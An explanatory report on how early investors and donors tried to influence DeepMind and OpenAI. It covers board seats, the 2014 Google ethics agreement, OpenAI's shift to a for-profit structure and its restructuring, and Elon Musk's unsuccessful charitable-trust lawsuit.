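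ERR News reported in September 2026 that the AI safety community is divided over whether to work at and invest in the labs or to support independent safety research that does not accelerate the AI race. Independent researchers have no shares whose value depends on their findings, so they can publish unwelcome results more freely. However, they have less access to unreleased models, and labs can use their discoveries to build more capable systems.

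Other critics would put policy first. They favour laws that make AI companies liable for the harm they cause, or limits on the size of training runs. Tallinn's own giving priorities have included certification for data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. One critic told him these plans were too complicated and put too little pressure on the companies. The critic preferred to fund local coalitions against new data centres and the tax breaks that come with them, because residents and environmental groups were already organising and could use existing law.

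Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI make this case to the public. Their supporters believe that only political pressure can stop a race that no company will leave by itself, and some fear that money from Anthropic's shareholders will discourage the whole movement from calling for a halt. MIRI has shifted from trying to solve the technical problem to campaigning for a halt.

Investors can take both approaches, as Tallinn has. Critics would have him drop the investments, or at least publish his worries about a company before he buys its shares, so that engineers considering a job there know what to watch for.

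But the alternatives can also go wrong. Another commenter put the return Dai missed at about 350 times the investment. Dai says he does not regret missing it, partly because he struggles to find recipients he can trust not to make things worse. He once wanted MIRI to campaign for a pause, but now that it does, he worries that it is too certain AI will escape human control and pays too little attention to other dangers.

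Defenders of safety work inside the labs often point to an imbalance in spending. One put annual investment in AI at more than $600 billion and annual spending on AI safety at less than $0.2 billion, so a sum that could double the safety effort would barely change the speed of the industry. This suggests that a small investor does little harm, but also that the same money would do much more good as a direct grant for safety research.

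### Facts and odds

Much of this dispute is about facts. Founders could disclose the offers they had, and early employees could say whether they would have joined without the safety-minded backers. Internal records could show whether rivals cut their testing short because of Anthropic. Even if all these facts were known, people could still disagree about whether to fund the lab, because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a careful developer can reduce the risk.

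Suppose funding a careful lab raises the chance that it, and not a careless one, builds the first extremely powerful system. Then:

reduction in risk = increase in the careful lab's chance of being first × (risk if a careless lab is first − risk if the careful lab is first)

If the funding makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the developer is the careful lab rather than a careless one, and the risk is 20% with a careful developer and 30% with a careless one, the investment removes 1 percentage point of risk. It reduces risk overall only if the extra competition adds less than that.

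If disaster is almost certain whoever builds the system, having a safer developer build it barely reduces the risk. According to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky's institute put humanity's chance of survival at 0% in April 2022. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what good it does if Anthropic builds the system that kills everyone slightly sooner than OpenAI would have. For people who hold this view, the only hope is to stop development before anyone succeeds, and another lab leaves less time to do that.

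People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely see little risk to reduce, and may welcome faster progress for its benefits. Under the formula, the case for investing is strongest for people who think the danger is serious but depends heavily on who builds the technology. Amodei, who has put the chance that things go wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%, belongs to this group.

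## What DeepMind's early investors could influence

DeepMind's outside shareholders owned part of the company for a little over three years. Google bought them all out in January 2014, so the influence they gained is easier to judge than that of early backers who still hold shares in other labs. The founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience; Shane Legg, an AI researcher he had met at University College London; and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as a person.

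### Finding a first investor

In 2010 AI programs could barely recognise a cat in a photograph, and most investors thought a company aiming at AGI was absurd. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), described Hassabis's search for money in a podcast interview with Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. For a while the closest Hassabis came to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as finding "God's algorithm".

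The founders had better luck among people who already expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Many of them met each year at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Peter Thiel funded. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis there and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky (who now wants every frontier lab shut down), and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, adds that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit, mainly for the chance of a minute with Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first large backer.

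In a 2009 lecture that Mallaby treats as the origin of DeepMind, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and said it might threaten humanity and escape control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and asked him the same question. Hassabis's pitch focused more on what AGI could do than on its dangers. Partners at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, later asked him what the product would be. Hassabis thought they had missed the point, since AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete.

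Thiel does not seem to have invested because he feared AI. At the 2009 summit, he said his biggest worry was that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. His foundation gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, but he had little reason to ask a lab to slow down when his main fear was delay.

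Founders Fund bought into the first large round, the Series A, at the urging of Luke Nosek, a partner who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Mallaby says the firm paid $2 million for half the company at a $4 million valuation, which must therefore be post-money. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. At the time, £1.4 million was a little over $2 million, so the two accounts roughly agree on how much Thiel invested.

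Thiel, DeepMind's largest investor, wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis insisted on London, and Nosek promised to fly over for board meetings. Thiel didn't get his way, even though he had not yet invested and the founders had almost no other potential sources of funding.

### The later rounds

Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's Series B and Series C, but not its Series A, and ended up with about 1%. Accounts of DeepMind's origins sometimes pair him with Thiel, as though the two had paid for the start of the company, and Tallinn has corrected this himself. He told Hsu in 2026 that he had known Hassabis since about 2011, which would be after DeepMind's founding. His money may have helped the existing company grow.

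Elon Musk also invested later, and his reported reason was closer to Tallinn's than to Thiel's. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a 2012 conversation in which Hassabis named AI among the dangers that could ruin Musk's plan to preserve humanity on Mars. Musk then invested $5 million, partly to monitor DeepMind's work. Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing's venture firm, Horizons Ventures, also invested, but it was a commercial investor with no known record of funding AI safety.

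As the rounds grew, Founders Fund became less willing to fund them. Nosek attended the board meetings and came back enthusiastic, but the partners who stayed in California were sceptical. Nosek told Hassabis that the firm would lead the Series C, but at the last minute it declined to lead and only participated. According to a LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel had lost interest in investing more by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

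This complicates the displacement argument in Tallinn's case. When a company's largest shareholder backs out of leading a round, the company may struggle to find other buyers. Tallinn's stake was too small for this to have mattered much, but even in the later rounds, it is far from clear that all of his money replaced someone else's.

### Shares and seats

The best evidence of who owned DeepMind is its annual return to Companies House, the British company register. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the share counts at the time of the sale. The percentages and values below are based on those counts and a sale price of $600 million. Tallinn's line uses his own estimate.

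| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | not given | about 1% | about $6 million |
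| Everyone else | about 6.2 million | about 38% | about $227 million |

Founders Fund started with half of DeepMind and bought more shares in later rounds, but dilution left it with little more than a quarter. That was more than any one of the three co-founders owned but less than their combined 30.7%, and they may also have held options. Pulse's article says that Founders Fund owned more than all three co-founders, which is true only if they are counted separately.

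Nosek and Tallinn both served on DeepMind's board. Tallinn's seat gave him much more access than his 1% stake would have, but it did not let him decide anything. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always held a board majority, so they could outvote Nosek and Tallinn even when the two agreed.

Nosek's firm, the one outside shareholder with a large stake, was also unlikely to pressure the founders, even if Tallinn had wanted an ally on a question of safety. Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of his partners' time. He thought an investor's job was to pick unusual companies and then leave them to succeed or fail on their own.

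### Whether the investors could have stopped the sale

On 26 January 2014, the day Google's purchase of DeepMind became public, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Facebook had also wanted to buy the company. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million. Hodson gives $600 million and Mallaby $650 million.

Hodson's sources told him that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. The LessWrong review, drawing on Mallaby's book, describes a company under growing financial strain, with Hassabis unenthusiastic about Google but tired of fundraising. Both accounts could be true, since DeepMind could probably have survived 2014 on its own, but not on the scale Hassabis had in mind. It lost £54 million in 2015 and £282 million in 2017, and Mallaby estimates that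 Google put close to $10 billion into its research over ten years.

Founders Fund was the only early investor with enough shares to block a special resolution, assuming each share carried one vote. Under English law, a company must pass a special resolution to change its articles of association, and this takes three quarters of the votes. Founders Fund held 27.4%. But Google could buy shares from willing owners without a special resolution, and many companies' articles include a "drag-along" clause, which lets a set majority of shareholders force the rest to sell. Venture investors often negotiate a separate veto over any sale. Whether Founders Fund had one is not public, but it stood to receive $164 million and so had little reason to use one.

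Musk tried to stop the deal, but Hassabis still sold to Google. By Isaacson's account, Musk and Nosek tried to raise money for an alternative in late 2013. They spent an hour on a video call with Hassabis, and Musk argued that Google co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

Musk was one of the richest people in the technology industry, owned three times as much of DeepMind as Tallinn did, and had help from a Founders Fund partner on the board. He still failed to persuade Hassabis, because Hassabis thought Google would get him to AGI sooner. To change his mind, the investors would have needed to offer him comparable money and computing power for years. Individuals who had invested a few million dollars between them could not have done that.

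Founders Fund may have affected DeepMind's future more by not leading the Series C, which Nosek had promised it would do, than by anything it asked for. If it had led the round, Hassabis would have had less fundraising to do and perhaps less reason to sell. This is conjecture, and one more round would not have covered the losses that followed. But threatening to withhold money does give a large investor leverage. Tallinn could not have used that threat, because losing a 1% shareholder hardly affects a company.

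### Who won the safety conditions

The founders negotiated with Google themselves. At one meeting, Hassabis and Suleyman deliberately avoided discussing price because they thought it would make them look ready to cash out and leave. Instead, they asked how much Google would spend on research and how it would handle safety. The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price* relays this account from Mallaby's book. The LessWrong review reports that Suleyman pushed hardest for a safety board.

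Google agreed to an ethics board, and Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms also ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Hodson gives the fullest description of the board. A person familiar with the transaction told him that both companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior London barristers drew up in the year before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so what is known of its terms comes largely from one anonymous person.

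In 2023, Tallinn also claimed to have taken part in the discussions that led Google to promise the board. The claim is plausible because a director would normally have known about the negotiations, and Tallinn had been funding work on the danger for years. The promise is the nearest thing in DeepMind's history to a safety decision that an investor helped bring about.

How much credit Tallinn deserves depends on whether the founders would have asked for a board without him. Suleyman's account suggests they would have. Tallinn could give the founders arguments, but they had the leverage with Google, which was paying for a team of researchers who might have left if Hassabis had walked away.

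The agreement had another weakness that investors could not have fixed by holding more shares. It was a contract between DeepMind and Google, and Google owned DeepMind after the sale. If Google broke the agreement, the company with the right to complain was Google's own subsidiary. The former shareholders would ordinarily have had no standing to enforce it.

### What became of the conditions

Later in 2014, Hassabis was setting up the ethics board inside Google, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. Five years after the sale, neither company had named the board's members. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, and that it met only once, at SpaceX's headquarters. Musk's chief of staff at the time recalled that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. Musk concluded that he could not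 restrain Google from within, and he helped start OpenAI in 2015.

This council may have been the Ethics Board in the contract or a separate group of advisers. Musk no longer owned any of DeepMind when it met, and he was probably included more because of his fame and his friendship with Page than because of his former 3% stake.

A more public attempt at oversight also ended badly. In 2016 DeepMind began work on Streams, an app that alerted hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened, and Suleyman set up an independent panel to review how the company handled medical data. In November 2018 Google moved the Streams team into its new health division, and the panel closed. Its members could criticise DeepMind, but their role depended on a company structure that Google could change.

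The founders sought stronger protection than the 2014 agreement gave them. For several years they negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure, closer to that of a nonprofit, arguing that no single corporation should control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Tallinn told Hsu that he has a lot of respect for Hassabis but is pretty sure Hassabis spends much of his effort navigating Google's internal politics.

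Hodson wrote that, besides the contract, DeepMind's good publicity and the loyalty of its researchers gave Hassabis leverage over Google, which did not want to lose those researchers to Facebook or Apple. Such loyalty gives power to a lab's leaders and staff rather than its investors, and that power lasts only while they are willing to use it.

The limit on military work has come under the most visible pressure. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 limits, co-wrote the post explaining the new policy. He argued there that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments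 that share their values should work together on AI that supports national security.

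## What early donors to OpenAI got for their money

Unlike DeepMind's investors, OpenAI's first backers were donors. They got no shares and most had no vote, so the only return they could get was influence over what the lab did. Elon Musk tried to gain it as the largest individual donor, and Open Philanthropy through a grant that came with a board seat.

### A billion dollars promised

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said its donors had committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had suggested. His co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to a statement OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued. Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

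The nonprofit's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, show how much arrived:

| Year | Donations received | Nonprofit's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| Total | $133.2 million | $107.8 million |

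OpenAI (2025) gave the same total for donations in a court filing, which is about 13% of the pledge. The split between years depends on the accounting method, because $20 million of the 2018 donations came from a pledge made in 2017, according to *Schedule O*, an attachment to OpenAI's 2018 return.

Most of the early money paid for researchers. Salaries took up nearly 60% of spending in 2016, including $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, the research director and another co-founder. But costs soon outgrew what donors would give. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got half, according to The Verge's trial log, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The major donors included Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, a foundation belonging to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Alameda Research, which bought its Anthropic shares a few years later. By 2021,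 the amount the nonprofit received in a year had fallen to $3,066.

### Musk's $38 million

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, or about 29% of the donations in the table. He confirmed the amount under oath in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The judge in his lawsuit had already listed it among the undisputed facts in a January ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The total includes quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020.

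There are other figures for Musk's donations. In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune, 2023). A year later OpenAI put the amount at less than $45 million. In March 2025 the judge considered whether "over $44 million" in gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The $38 million figure is more reliable than these because it dates from after the two sides had exchanged financial records.

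Legal Reader relays a claim that Musk's $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding. Musk had given about $28 million by the time he left the board in February 2018, and he gave just under $10 million afterwards. OpenAI received $47 million in 2016 and 2017, so the percentage fits its first two years, but it cannot be true of the whole period to 2020.

At first this money came with influence. Musk was co-chair of the board with Altman. Two months before the launch, Altman had suggested that they also start a safety board, whose approval would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction. He also paid in instalments, so he could withhold later payments.

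In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed whether to create a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. When the talks went badly, he told the others that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

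Altman later testified that losing Musk's gifts left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". But Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, and Musk lost much of his leverage. He had won a verbal assurance but not control of OpenAI. Thirteen months after he left the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm. His lawsuit over the gifts failed in May 2026 because the jury found he had sued too late.

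Musk told the court that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "without me, it would not exist". He may have been essential to starting OpenAI, but that gave him no lasting say in its direction.

### A grant for a board seat

Open Philanthropy made a more deliberate attempt to buy influence. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

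Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would pay for. It thought that a few companies at the front of AI research would largely determine whether safety research had good working conditions and was taken seriously, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading candidates. It gave OpenAI much more than it had given any group that worked only on reducing AI risk because it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years.

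Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and press for careful analysis of future policy problems. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely at its launch, but Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secret. It saw this partial disagreement as another reason to be involved.

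The announcement also disclosed unusually close ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that informal relationships would help the two organisations communicate, which is probably true. But it also said that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Because the conflict of interest was disclosed, readers could give that judgement less weight, but the announcement offered no independent assessment.

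The $30 million bought Karnofsky a vote, a right to see internal information and a formal role in overseeing safety, in addition to conversations with OpenAI's researchers. A well-connected outsider could have those conversations without donating. Jaan Tallinn, who offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but put no money in, still met its researchers regularly, Semafor reported.

It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. In a later interview he said that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at "a crucial early time". He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse by speeding up AI, and agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Someone who had reread the correspondence about the grant and discussed it with Karnofsky wrote that he had made room for safety concerns on the board and encouraged the other leaders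 to spend time on them. The same person was unsure what could legally be made public, and noted that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes.

These general accounts describe effort. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had set a stricter test, whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". To show that the partnership passed, Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy would need to identify a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without it. Karnofsky may have influenced several decisions, but the accounts do not show that he influenced any.

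Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, and one observer has speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Some people concerned about AI safety think the real mistake was giving up the seat, because the seat was what made the grant valuable.

### Investors take over the bill

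By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they could not build artificial general intelligence on donations, which never reached $50 million in a year. Training a system to play the video game Dota had taken far more computing power than they expected. That July Sutskever estimated that the necessary hardware might cost up to $10 billion in all, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

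In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and could receive at most $20 billion in profits. It added $2 billion in 2021 and in 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion, with profits on each investment capped at six times the amount invested. Any profits left after all investors had reached their caps would go to the nonprofit. But the caps totaled more than $250 billion, and the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it in under four years.

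The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI said its mission would come before investors' returns. But all employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property moved to the for-profit, which is why the nonprofit's spending fell so sharply in 2019. Before the change, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

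A donor's main leverage is the prospect of another gift, and OpenAI no longer needed one. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered about a third of the lab's spending in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times the total that donors gave between 2016 and 2020, and by 2023 Microsoft had committed about a hundred times that total.

Microsoft could also negotiate terms that donors did not have. Under its 2019 agreement, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got the sole right to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Donors who give general support normally have no such contract, and their money is usually spent by the time a disagreement arises.

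Defenders of the change can fairly say that without it, OpenAI would probably have been a small lab with little influence on how others built AI. Karnofsky was on the board when it happened and may well have supported it. The important question for a backer concerned about safety was whether the nonprofit's directors could still overrule the business when they needed to.

### The board against the company

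On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They did not need permission from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, or from any other investor.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that he had been tempted to do pure research there and would have had "a much easier life", according to Lopatto's coverage for The Verge. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had a financial stake in the for-profit, which would have been worth far less without its researchers. Altman was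 back as chief executive within five days of his firing.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo is the only director from that time who still has a seat, Inside Philanthropy reports.

The crisis offers only limited evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous project. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors also explained their decision poorly, which made it easier for staff to side with Altman. A board that had published clear evidence of danger might have kept more support.

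Even so, the episode shows that the directors' legal power meant little without the staff's support. They could choose who ran OpenAI but could not stop researchers from leaving for Microsoft, which could give them jobs and computing power. This also weakens the argument that Open Philanthropy should have fought to keep its seat. The directors who dismissed Altman had a majority and still lost, so one more vote probably would not have changed the outcome.

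### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI's investors next pushed to change its structure. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had agreed to invest $30 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The $10 billion at stake was about 75 times everything that donors had given by 2020. OpenAI at first planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who, unlike the donors, had legal authority over the charity.

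The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

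The caps disappeared, so the Foundation exchanged a claim on whatever was left after investors reached their limits for an ordinary share of the whole company. A simplified calculation shows who gained. Suppose that investors and staff would have received the first $250 billion of profit under the old rules and the nonprofit everything after that:

old arrangement = total profit − $250 billion

new arrangement = 26% × total profit

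If the old caps had totaled $250 billion, the Foundation would have received all profit above that. It now gets 26% of all profit, which is worth more only if OpenAI's lifetime profit is below about $338 billion. If OpenAI earns $300 billion, the Foundation gets $78 billion instead of $50 billion. If it earns $1 trillion, the Foundation gets $260 billion instead of $750 billion. This comparison is simplified, because the old caps were higher than $250 billion and rising, new share sales will dilute the 26%, and the warrant may add to it.

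The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on the outcome OpenAI's founders designed the caps for, in which one company earns an enormous part of the world's income from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He accepts that the deal was much better for the nonprofit than OpenAI's previous plan, but compares it to talking a mugger down to half your money. OpenAI answers that the new structure lets it raise the capital it needs, and that the Foundation's wealth will grow with the company.

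The Foundation's right to appoint and remove all of the Group's directors matters more to the early donors than the money, none of which is theirs. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to fix or delay a model before release. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so in most disputes they would be supervising themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, questioning whether the Foundation is independent of Altman.

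Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception. He sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's meetings as an observer. OpenAI has said a second director will move to the same position within a year of the restructuring. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who shared a house with Karnofsky when Open Philanthropy made its grant, is now also a director of the Foundation.

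## Can a donor enforce the purpose of a gift? Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's early donors could not vote against its turn towards profit, so Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, went to court. He said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that made them rich. In May 2026 he lost because he had sued too late, and the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

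### What a donor can enforce

A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property and intends to bind the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. The giver does not have to use the word "trust", but merely hoping that the recipient will use the property that way is not enough.

Most gifts to charities are unrestricted, meaning the charity can spend them on anything that serves its general purpose. A university that receives $1 million without conditions can spend it on salaries or a new roof. If the donor gives the money only for malaria research and the university accepts it on those terms, the gift is restricted, and spending it on the roof is a breach.

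The distinction mattered because OpenAI's purpose, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, is very broad. A charity may own a business, and OpenAI's directors could argue that a for-profit subsidiary was the best way to fund the mission. Musk therefore needed to show that he gave on the narrower condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. According to Fortune (2025), the judge indicated that the entire case would depend on whether he had made a binding agreement of this kind with Altman and Brockman.

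Even a donor who attached a condition often lacks standing, the right to bring a claim in court. Once the gift is complete, the money no longer belongs to the donor, and the public is supposed to benefit from it. States leave it to the attorney general to represent the public by investigating charities, suing their directors or negotiating changes. Limiting donors' standing also protects charities from lawsuits by every donor who dislikes a new policy.

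California allows some exceptions. A charity's directors and officers can sue over a breach of charitable trust. People with a contractual or property interest in the assets can also sue, as can anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk would have had an easier route as a director, but he had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he had to persuade the court that his emails and conversations with the founders gave him an interest of his own.

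### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. By November the complaint contained 26 claims, including fraud, racketeering and breaches of competition law, some of them against Microsoft.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", Law360 reported. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* notes that his standing was uncertain too. Still, she thought an unlawful conversion could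 do enough public harm to justify an early trial.

Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but Musk continued his lawsuit. In August 2025 the judge dismissed his racketeering claims for lack of detail, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. That October, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts.

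In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she found the evidence unclear, which is a reason to hold a trial. Musk's claims of fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit one has no fair right to) also survived against OpenAI. She narrowed the case against Microsoft but kept the allegation that it had helped OpenAI breach the trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

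Days before the trial, Musk dropped the fraud claims to simplify the case. The jury would hear the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, while the competition claims were left for a later stage. Judges traditionally decide both kinds of claim before the jury, so the nine jurors would only advise Gonzalez Rogers. Fortune (2026) reported that she would hold a second phase on remedies if Musk won.

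### The arguments at trial

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's best argument for a binding condition was his 2017 ultimatum that he would stop giving unless the other founders committed to the nonprofit. Altman reassured him, and Musk kept giving, even after he left the board. If a donor will give only on one condition, and the recipient agrees and takes the money, the result looks a lot like a restricted gift.

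Musk also argued that the founders had profited from the breach, which was the basis of the unjust enrichment claim. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes his claim that Altman "stole a charity" by creating the for-profit business. This argument would matter even to donors who accept that OpenAI needed investors, because a charity can raise commercial money without making its leaders rich.

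In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge ruled that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, could testify that companies have strong incentives to pursue very capable AI despite the risks. She thought this could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments in pursuit of profit. But she excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

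According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the lab had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure, provided that he controlled it. This makes it harder to believe that he considered the nonprofit form essential when he gave the money, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because a donor can offer to renegotiate a condition without releasing the other side from it.

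OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives. He had founded a rival lab, xAI, in 2023 and bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. A competitor can still have a valid claim, so OpenAI added an "unclean hands" defence, under which a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. It accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to build a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

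### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims came too late. The limitation period, the time within which a claimant must sue, was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The Ringer (2026) gives the two periods the other way round, but three years for the trust claim fits other accounts of the verdict better. The clock starts when the claimant knows, or should know, about the wrong. Counting back from the federal complaint gives these cut-off dates:

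breach of charitable trust: 5 August 2024 − 3 years = 5 August 2021

unjust enrichment: 5 August 2024 − 2 years = 5 August 2022

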